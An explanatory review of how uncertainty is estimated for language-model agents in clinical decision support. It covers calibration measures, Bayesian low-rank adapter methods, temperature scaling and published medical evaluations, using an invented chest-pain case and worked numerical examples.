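# Uncertainty estimates for language-model agents in clinical decision support: Bayesian, ensemble and sampling methods and their limits

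## What clinical language-model agents do and how an uncertainty estimate is judged

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a list of possible diagnoses or a suggestion for the next test. Developers now build some of it on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. A language-model agent works in several steps instead of giving a single reply. It asks questions, calls other programs (its tools), reads the results and then advises or acts. According to the short review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), agents extend older decision support by planning toward a goal, using tools and adjusting to intermediate results.

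An uncertainty estimate is a number that expresses how likely the agent's advice is to be wrong. Researchers obtain it by comparing separately trained networks, running one network many times with parts of it switched off, repeating a question and counting how often the answers agree, or asking the model for a percentage. The estimate should match the actual rate of error and help distinguish wrong advice from correct advice, but it can do one of these well and fail at the other.

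In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness that began in the morning. The hospital's agent reads her record and finds high blood pressure, hormone tablets and a ten-hour flight the week before. Her heart tracing and first blood test for heart-muscle damage are normal. The agent sends her chest X-ray to an image classifier, a separate network that returns a probability for each of several findings. The classifier returns 0.10 for pneumonia. The agent then asks for a D-dimer, a blood test that rises when the body breaks down a clot, and the result is high. The agent concludes that a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) is the most likely diagnosis, recommends a CT scan of those arteries the same day, and states its confidence as 80%.

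The doctor has to decide how far to trust the 80%. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps from record to advice, and an error could have occurred at any of them. A drug may be missing from the record, an X-ray may be blurred, or the agent may have given the flight too much weight. Uncertainties at separate steps do not simply multiply, so even a good estimate for each step would not determine the final figure.

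Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an agent that interviews patients before they see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it took histories by text chat from 100 patients, up to five days before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE runs on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning. It keeps an updated patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan, and it chooses each question to fill in missing information instead of following a script. A physician watched every chat by video link, ready to stop it, but never had to. Chart review eight weeks after the visits showed that AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three entries contained it in 75%. Those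 averages are good, but a doctor cannot tell from them whether a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis.

Most clinical use in 2026 is more modest. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, gave the rate of use as 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers. These figures cover AI of every kind, and the share that involves agents is unknown. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, described a similar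 pattern at a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with an assistant in the record system over five months, mostly to find information and write notes.

Most studies of language models in medicine use artificial cases. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Exam-style tasks made up 37% of them and simulated scenarios another 40%. Unlike a real case of chest pain, a typical exam question supplies every relevant fact in one paragraph and guarantees that one of four options is right. Of the 1,048 studies that used real patient data, 19 were prospective randomized trials. Few studies measure uncertainty, at least in ophthalmology. Of the 187 studies in the review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*,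 176 measured accuracy and five measured calibration or uncertainty.

### How a model produces an answer, and what a developer can see

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point the network computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

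The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. At temperature $T = 1$, the probabilities are the network's own. A lower $T$ concentrates them on the highest-scoring token, and a higher $T$ spreads them more evenly across the tokens.

The random draw of each token is the main reason one question can yield different answers. Suppose that after the words "The most likely diagnosis is" the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "pulmonary", 0.25 to "acute" (the start of "acute coronary syndrome", a threatened heart attack) and the rest to other tokens. About six out of ten runs will continue with "pulmonary". Each token also affects all the tokens after it, so a run that has drawn "acute" will probably go on to give reasons for a heart diagnosis. Small changes in the wording of the question can also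 change the answer.

The 0.60 is therefore a probability for the next token, not the probability that the woman has an embolism. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are three strings with one meaning, and the model divides its probability among them. For this reason Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend computing uncertainty over meanings when correctness depends on meaning.

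A developer's access to a model's internals depends on who holds the model. With an open-weight model, the developer downloads the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and runs the model on local machines, as Yuksel's hospital does with Qwen3-235B. The developer can then see every raw score and alter the network, for example by switching off units at random or by training several low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) on top of it. Monte Carlo dropout, averaging over the model's weights, and ensembles that a hospital trains for itself all require this kind of access.

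Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own machines, and developers send text through an interface and mainly get text back. Some interfaces also return the logarithms of the token probabilities, but developers cannot count on this. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, users report that requesting them from much of OpenAI's GPT-5 series produces the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 returned some. Developers often cannot set the temperature either. According to a table that a user posted in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, and GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only with its reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests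 to many providers. Developers also cannot turn off that model's written reasoning, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning of several newer Claude models, so people who inspect a transcript cannot read it.

That leaves methods that work on text. A developer can repeat the question at the provider's settings and count how many answers agree, ask for a stated confidence, or put the case to models from several companies. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) proposes surrogate modeling as a way around closed interfaces, with a model that the developer can inspect standing in for the one that gave the advice. But the resulting probabilities describe the stand-in, which may fail on different patients than the original model does.

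### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself and remains no matter how good the model is. A high D-dimer after a long flight is consistent with a clot but also with an infection, so patients with identical findings can have different diseases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. If a patient had a rare clotting disorder that hardly appears in the training text, much of the uncertainty about the diagnosis would be epistemic.

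Lin and colleagues give the standard way to split the two. Let $x$ be the case, $y$ the diagnosis and $\theta$ the weights of a network, with several settings of the weights plausible given the training data. $H$ stands for entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

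The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual networks, is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between diagnosis and weights, is the epistemic part and measures how much the networks disagree.

If two equally plausible networks each assign 50% to embolism and 50% to infection, their average is 50:50 and the total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one instead assigns 100% to embolism and the other 100% to infection, the average and total entropy are the same, but the entropy is all epistemic, because each prediction has zero entropy on its own and the two predictions differ.

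A deployed language model has a single set of weights, so the epistemic term is zero by construction and the formula counts missing knowledge as noise in the case. Much of the work on ensembles and dropout aims to recover that term. The distinction matters in practice because an agent should respond to an ambiguous request by questioning the patient or doctor, and to a gap in knowledge by searching the literature or referring the case. Tools blur the distinction somewhat. The noise from a poor X-ray is aleatoric when the classifier reads it, but the agent can reduce that noise by requesting a second film.

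### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. If a calibrated agent gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred pieces of advice, about eighty should be correct. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, so one outcome cannot confirm or refute the 80% given for the woman with chest pain. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale.

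The table lists ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, each with three confidence scores. The bottom rows give the measures defined in the following paragraphs.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
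| 6 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ECE (ten bins) | | 0.33 | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Brier score | | 0.326 | 0.240 | 0.252 |

Score A ranks the errors perfectly, since every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But it is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 93% and only 60% of the answers are right. A doctor who took the 0.90 at face value would expect nine in ten of those answers to be right, but all four are wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, but it doesn't help find the errors. Score C is middling on both counts, which is closer to what real systems produce.

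Real models can also discriminate well while being poorly calibrated. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open-weight models, most of them released before 2025, on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and practice tests. The models only answered questions and did not act as agents. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options shuffled each time, and the spread of its choices was used as the uncertainty score. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, discriminated best but was among the worst calibrated, and it answered only about half of the questions correctly in the six common specialties. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration either. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated.

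### The three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, an evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers $n_m$ in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

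With ten equal bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, each including its lower edge), Score C's values fall into three bins. Three of the four answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right, a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. Two of the four at 0.70 are right, a gap of 0.20, and one of the two at 0.40 is right, a gap of 0.10. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16.

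With so few cases, the ECE is sensitive to single answers. If one of the right answers at 0.90 had been wrong, the ECE would have been 0.26. It also cannot reach zero, however good the score, because four answers can be 75% or 100% right but never 90%. Even the most favorable outcomes for Score C give an ECE of 0.08. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Using twenty bins instead of ten separates Score A's two values and raises its ECE from 0.33 to 0.39 on the same data. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can even reverse the ranking of methods. Small samples are common in medicine, where evaluators want results for each specialty. The clinical psychology set in *Mind the Gap* has 106 questions, or about eleven per bin if they spread evenly over ten bins. If the true accuracy is 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy of eleven answers by about 12 percentage points.

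The Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $Y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a base-rate term that depends only on overall accuracy. For Score B, these terms are 0, 0 and 0.24, which give a Brier score of 0.24. Score A has the same base-rate term and the largest possible reward, also 0.24, but its calibration penalty of 0.326 brings its Brier score to 0.326. The useless constant therefore gets a better Brier score than the perfect ranking. A developer who knew that Score A's 0.90 means "wrong" could relabel its values and reduce its Brier score to zero. Relabeling can't improve Score B because it gives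 every case the same value.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1,\, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1,\, Y_j = 0)$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, of which Score C earns 15 points. A score with a high AUROC may measure little besides answer length. This can happen when the score adds up token log-probabilities, because the total grows with the length of the answer, and long answers are also more often wrong. The risk is especially high for agents because their trajectories vary so much in length.

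### Deferral and temperature scaling

A system defers when it declines to answer and passes the case to a clinician. It usually does this when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among answered cases changes as the threshold falls and coverage, the share of cases answered, grows. With Score A, the system can answer six of the ten cases without an error. The error rate is 14% at seven cases, 25% at eight, 33% at nine and 40% at ten. Score B gives no basis for choosing which cases to answer, so its expected error rate is 40% at every level of coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), taken as the average error rate over the ten steps, is 0.11 for Score A and 0.40 for Score B. If any answers are wrong, AURC stays above zero even with a perfect ranking, so comparing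 AURC between two models partly compares their accuracy.

A threshold of "at least 90% sure" makes sense only if answers given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time, and Score A would let all ten answers through. The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The developer fits the $T$ of the softmax formula on labeled cases so that the probabilities match the outcomes as closely as possible, without changing how the model samples. If a classifier's raw scores for four diagnoses are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the first diagnosis gets a probability of 0.83 at $T = 1$ and 0.58 at $T = 2$. The order of the four diagnoses stays the same, so the correction changes the confidence but not the accuracy.

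A developer without access to raw scores can apply the same idea to a stated percentage by converting it to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, dividing by $T$, and converting back. For Score A the best-fitting $T$ is about 3.9, which turns 0.95 into 0.68 and 0.90 into 0.64. The AUROC stays at 1, the Brier score improves from 0.326 to 0.224, and the ECE with ten bins falls from 0.33 to 0.06. However, the four wrong answers still have a confidence of 64%, and no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. With twenty bins, which separate the two confidence levels, the ECE rises from 0.39 to 0.45. Score A needs a correction that can also shift the log-odds up or down, which requires fitting a second number on the same labeled cases.

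## Bayesian averaging over a model's weights

Bayesian averaging combines the predictions of many possible versions of a network, whereas temperature scaling adjusts the output of one trained network. Each version's prediction is weighted by how well that version fits the training data. Where the versions disagree, the averaged probability moves away from 0 and 1. The amount of disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, which a single network does not provide.

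### From prior to prediction

The calculation starts with a prior, $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ before it has seen any training data. The usual choice is a bell curve centered on zero, which favors small weights. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution over weights after training:

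$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction for a new case $x$ is then an average over the posterior. In practice a program draws $N$ sets of weights from the posterior and takes the mean of their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x,\theta_n)$$

Suppose only two networks, A and B, are possible, each with a prior probability of 0.5. On three labeled cases, A assigns the correct diagnoses probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, whose product is 0.28. B assigns them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, whose product is 0.12. The posterior probability of A is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12) = 0.7, and that of B is 0.3. For the woman with chest pain, A gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.4, so the Bayesian prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Ordinary training would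 keep only A, the better network, and the prediction would be 0.9. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty. If thirty cases favored A at the same rate, its posterior probability would exceed 0.999 and the Bayesian prediction would also be 0.90.

### The entropy split in numbers

For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probability $p$, the entropy in nats is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where one bit is 0.693 nats. The table splits the total entropy into its aleatoric and epistemic parts for two invented sets of five versions.

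| | Versions that disagree | Versions that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of embolism | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the versions (aleatoric) | 0.399 | 0.693 |
| Remainder (epistemic) | 0.294 | 0 |

A version at 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325, and a version at 0.5 has 0.693, so the mean in the first set is (4 × 0.325 + 0.693)/5 = 0.399. A doctor shown only the average prediction would see 50% for both sets. In the first set, four of the five versions give fairly confident but conflicting predictions, which suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer. In the second set, the findings are ambiguous under every version, so another test on the patient would help more than another model.

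Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, used the epistemic term to choose which examples to label. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads images and text, to match graphs to formulas. Starting from ten labeled examples, they repeatedly scored 1,000 unlabeled ones, added labels for the ten with the largest epistemic term, and trained again. By the end, most of the Bayesian methods assigned higher probabilities to the right answers than ordinary fine-tuning with examples chosen by total entropy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the epistemic term, because the methods also differed in how they made predictions. Still, a hospital could use the same procedure to choose which cases its specialists should label.

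### Why large models need a shortcut

The denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule is a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 8 billion weights would have 2 to the power of 8 billion settings. Sampling algorithms avoid computing this sum by moving from setting to setting and visiting more probable settings more often, but they need an enormous number of steps when there are many weights. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) ran such an algorithm on about 7,000 weights in a final layer on top of the small language model DistilBERT, using 30 simple questions with three options each. Even at this scale, the posterior average was sometimes highly confident and wrong.

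Most practical methods therefore leave the large model fixed and treat only a low-rank adapter as uncertain. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters with about 4.5 million weights in total on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. A bell curve over all the adapter weights would still need a table of about 20 trillion variances and covariances, so every method simplifies further.

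### Laplace, variational and training-free methods

The Laplace approximation starts from an adapter that a developer has trained in the ordinary way. It measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, and places a bell curve there with covariance

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $F$ is the measured curvature, $\lambda$ is the inverse variance of the prior, and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a single weight with $\lambda = 1$, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01, so the data strongly constrain the weight. A curvature of zero gives a variance of 1, the same as the prior, because the data contain no information about that weight. The method needs no second round of training. However, it describes only the area around one solution, as Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) point out in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of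 LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, and the result depends on where ordinary training stopped.

Variational methods learn the spread during training. The developer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$, such as independent bell curves, and adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is higher when $q$ puts more probability on weights that fit the data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior and penalizes $q$ for collapsing to a point. With $\beta = 1$, maximizing this expression brings $q$ as close to the true posterior as its family of distributions allows.

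BLoB, a variational method from 2024, learns a mean and a variance for every weight in $A$ and keeps $B$ fixed after training. To answer a question, it typically draws ten versions of $A$ and runs the whole model with each. Later methods make fewer quantities random. ScalaBL randomizes only a vector of $r$ numbers between $B$ and $A$, where $r$ is the rank. DALorRA (Zhang and colleagues) learns the probability of switching each of the adapter's $r$ components on or off, which adds only 520 trainable numbers on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.1 million for BLoB. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), small random matrices generate both $A$ and $B$, and a learned transformation lets their distribution differ from a bell curve. Xiang and colleagues make only the final layer random, so the rest of the model runs once per question and only the last step, which takes little compute,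 is repeated.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to the weights of an already trained adapter, with no variational training. It searches for the largest noise level that leaves the fit to a set of labeled examples almost unchanged. Samplawski and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.003 in the ratio of the losses. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends on the tolerance the developer picks, and only loosely on Bayes' rule.

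### Accuracy, calibration and cost

The 2026 papers mostly test fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. The models do not act as agents in these tests.

Lin, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on six such question sets. On the smaller version of WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two names fits a blank, ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.308, and Bayesian-LoRA reached 70.9% with an ECE of 0.049. The ECE was 0.078 with Laplace, 0.094 with BLoB and 0.128 with temperature scaling. But Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on only two of the six sets. On the harder of two sets of science questions, its ECE was 0.092, compared with 0.046 for temperature scaling. Its advantage over temperature scaling was clearer on mathematics problems with the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B. Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration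 error for the model's written reasoning from 0.090 to 0.063, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.089. Accuracy remained near 62%.

Two of the papers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA and tested it on both those questions and college chemistry. Xiang and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.083 to 0.023 on the science questions and from 0.287 to 0.103 on chemistry. Zhang and colleagues reduced it from 0.098 to 0.031 and from 0.325 to 0.146. Accuracy stayed at about 88% on the science questions and was about 50% on chemistry. The averaged models were therefore less overconfident on unfamiliar material, but their confidence still differed from their accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points on average.

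Comparisons across these papers are shaky. For BLoB on the same model and WinoGrande set, Xiang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.058 and Zhang and colleagues report 0.088, a larger gap than many of those between competing methods. Each team also had an interest in the method it proposed. Samplawski and colleagues, who created ScalaBL, did too, but they report that temperature scaling, which needs less compute, performed about as well as BLoB and TFB on OpenBookQA at every model size they tried. They attribute this to the base models already being able to answer most of the questions, which left little new for an adapter to learn.

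The benefit also depends on the amount of training data. In one set of WinoGrande results, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.241 with 160 training examples, compared with 0.119 for BLoB. With 10,234 examples, the ECE was 0.047 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.028 for BLoB. Bayesian averaging therefore looks most useful to a hospital that has a few hundred labeled cases, though having so few cases would also make it hard for the hospital to check the result.

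The main cost comes when the model answers, as the table shows. An ordinary adapter on the same model has a value of 1.

| Method | Versions per answer | Training time | Answering time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | not applicable | 1.12 | 4.4 | Lin, Guan and colleagues |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.11 | 6.3 | Lin, Guan and colleagues |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 2.8 | Lin, Guan and colleagues |
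| BLoB | 10 | 1.06 | 10.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DALorRA | 10 | 0.60–0.72 | 6.2–7.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

The last-layer method of Xiang and colleagues produces answers roughly ten times faster than BLoB. The Laplace method also needs extra memory, and Samplawski and colleagues found that the amount grows steeply with the size of the base model.

Agents write free text, and ten different paragraphs cannot be averaged directly. In one test of free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues used trivia questions from TriviaQA. They drew several versions of the adapter, had each write an answer, and took the share of exactly matching answers as the confidence. DALorRA answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.052, and BLoB answered 64.4% correctly, with an ECE of 0.045. Both had an AUROC of 0.82. Exact matching works for short names and dates but would count "PE" and "pulmonary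 embolism" as different answers.

### Tests on medical questions

Few tests of these methods use medical questions. The most direct is by Samplawski and colleagues, who used SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images. They took the yes-or-no questions in English, such as whether a picture contains the liver, and used 1,681 for training, 355 for fitting the temperature and 358 for testing. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Its last column is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the right answer. A lower NLL is better, and confident errors raise it sharply.

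| Method | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 2B | ECE, 4B | ECE, 8B | NLL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 89.2% | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.980 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.2% | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.270 |
| Laplace | 89.1% | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| BLoB | 88.6% | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.276 |
| ScalaBL | 87.7% | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.265 |
| TFB | 88.5% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.582 |

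A model that answered every question with 50% confidence would have an NLL of 0.693. The ordinary adapter did worse, despite being right 89% of the time, because it was nearly certain about many of its errors. BLoB and ScalaBL corrected most of this overconfidence, but so did temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number and a single run of the model. Laplace worked well on the smallest model but did not improve ECE on the largest. The differences in accuracy mean little, since chance alone moves a score on 358 questions by about 1.7 percentage points.

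The same team then added random noise to the test images to simulate poor image quality. At the highest noise level, the ordinary 8B model remained confident in its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace gave those answers much higher entropy, which is appropriate when an X-ray is unreadable. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

Lin, Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, then tested it on the health questions of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. ECE was 0.342 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.174 with temperature scaling, 0.176 with Laplace, 0.164 with BLoB and 0.129 with Bayesian-LoRA. Accuracy was only 47% to 51%. Bayesian-LoRA was the best calibrated, but its ECE was more than twice the 0.057 it had on the questions it was trained for. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) used medical exam questions, but it tested small text classifiers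 and approximated Bayesian inference with dropout.

### The probability of a disease

Doctors use the word "Bayesian" for a different calculation. Before a test, a patient has some probability of disease, the pre-test probability, which depends on how common the disease is among similar patients. The test result turns it into a post-test probability. In terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$, the rule is

$$\text{post-test odds} = \text{pre-test odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

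The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the result occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Suppose D-dimer is high in 95% of patients with an embolism and in 50% of comparable patients without one, which gives a ratio of 1.9. A high result then raises a pre-test probability of 20% to 32%, and one of 5% to 9%. The agent's 80% after the high D-dimer would be correct only if the woman's pre-test probability had been 68%.

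Averaging over weights does not perform this update, because it represents uncertainty about which version of the network is right, and all the versions may share the same wrong estimate of how common a disease is. If the training text consists largely of exam cases in which the dramatic diagnosis is correct, every version may overestimate the probability of embolism, and the epistemic term will be small because the versions agree.

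Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether a language model's own probabilities could serve as pre-test probabilities. They used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values into a paragraph of text and gave it, without worked examples, to two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat.

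The team obtained probabilities from the model in three ways. First, it asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options, and converted the raw scores of the two options into a probability. Second, it asked how likely the disease was and recorded the stated percentage. Third, it trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict the disease from the model's internal numerical representation of the text. As a baseline, it trained XGBoost on the original table of measurements. The team used five-fold cross-validation to keep the training and test patients separate.

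AUROC is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient without it. It averaged 0.499 for the option scores (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519) and 0.509 for the stated percentages (0.487 to 0.531), no better than guessing. The option scores and stated percentages also had little, no or sometimes negative correlation with the baseline's probabilities. XGBoost on the original measurements was the best method overall. XGBoost on the internal representations came close, and nearly matched it for sepsis.

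The ECE values, for the version without the patients' sex, race or ethnicity, were as follows.

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, option scores | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, stated percentage | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, representation with XGBoost | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3, option scores | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
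| Llama 3, stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3, representation with XGBoost | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The option scores stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient, so it is an accident that they seem better calibrated than the baseline for sepsis. A constant score of 0.33 differs from the true rates of 43%, 16% and 11% by 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22, which is close to the errors in the table. The stated percentages were unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the text, Llama 3's ECE for heart failure dropped from 0.77 to 0.01, a change far too large for sex to explain medically.

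XGBoost learned from patients at the same hospital, while the language models had no way to know how common each disease was there. This difference could explain the language models' poor calibration but not their AUROC of 0.5, because ranking patients by risk does not require knowing the overall rate. The wording of the diagnosis was not the cause either, since the models only had to choose between two letters. XGBoost performed well on the models' internal representations, which shows that the networks had encoded useful information about the patients that was not reflected in their next-token probabilities. The study used two models from 2023 and 2024, gave them no symptoms or history, and involved no agent, so it does not establish how a 2026 agent with a full record would perform.

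*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to explicitly update the probabilities of candidate diagnoses. A language model writes synthetic patient descriptions for each diagnosis. An algorithm compares them with the real case and gives more probability to diagnoses whose descriptions resemble it. A clinician can supply the prior probabilities. On 300 short descriptions of mouth lesions, the method could still reach the correct diagnosis when given a deliberately misleading prior. It depends on how realistic the synthetic patients are, and it needs a fixed list of diagnoses.

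### Limits of the posterior

On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter holds less than 0.1% of the weights. Every version in the average shares the other 8 billion, which stay fixed. If the base model learned nothing about a rare clotting disorder, and the fine-tuning data do not mention it, all the versions may confidently miss it. Their agreement would then make the epistemic term low when a doctor most needs a warning. Training several networks separately is another way to obtain different versions, but if those networks are adapters on one base model, they have the same weakness.

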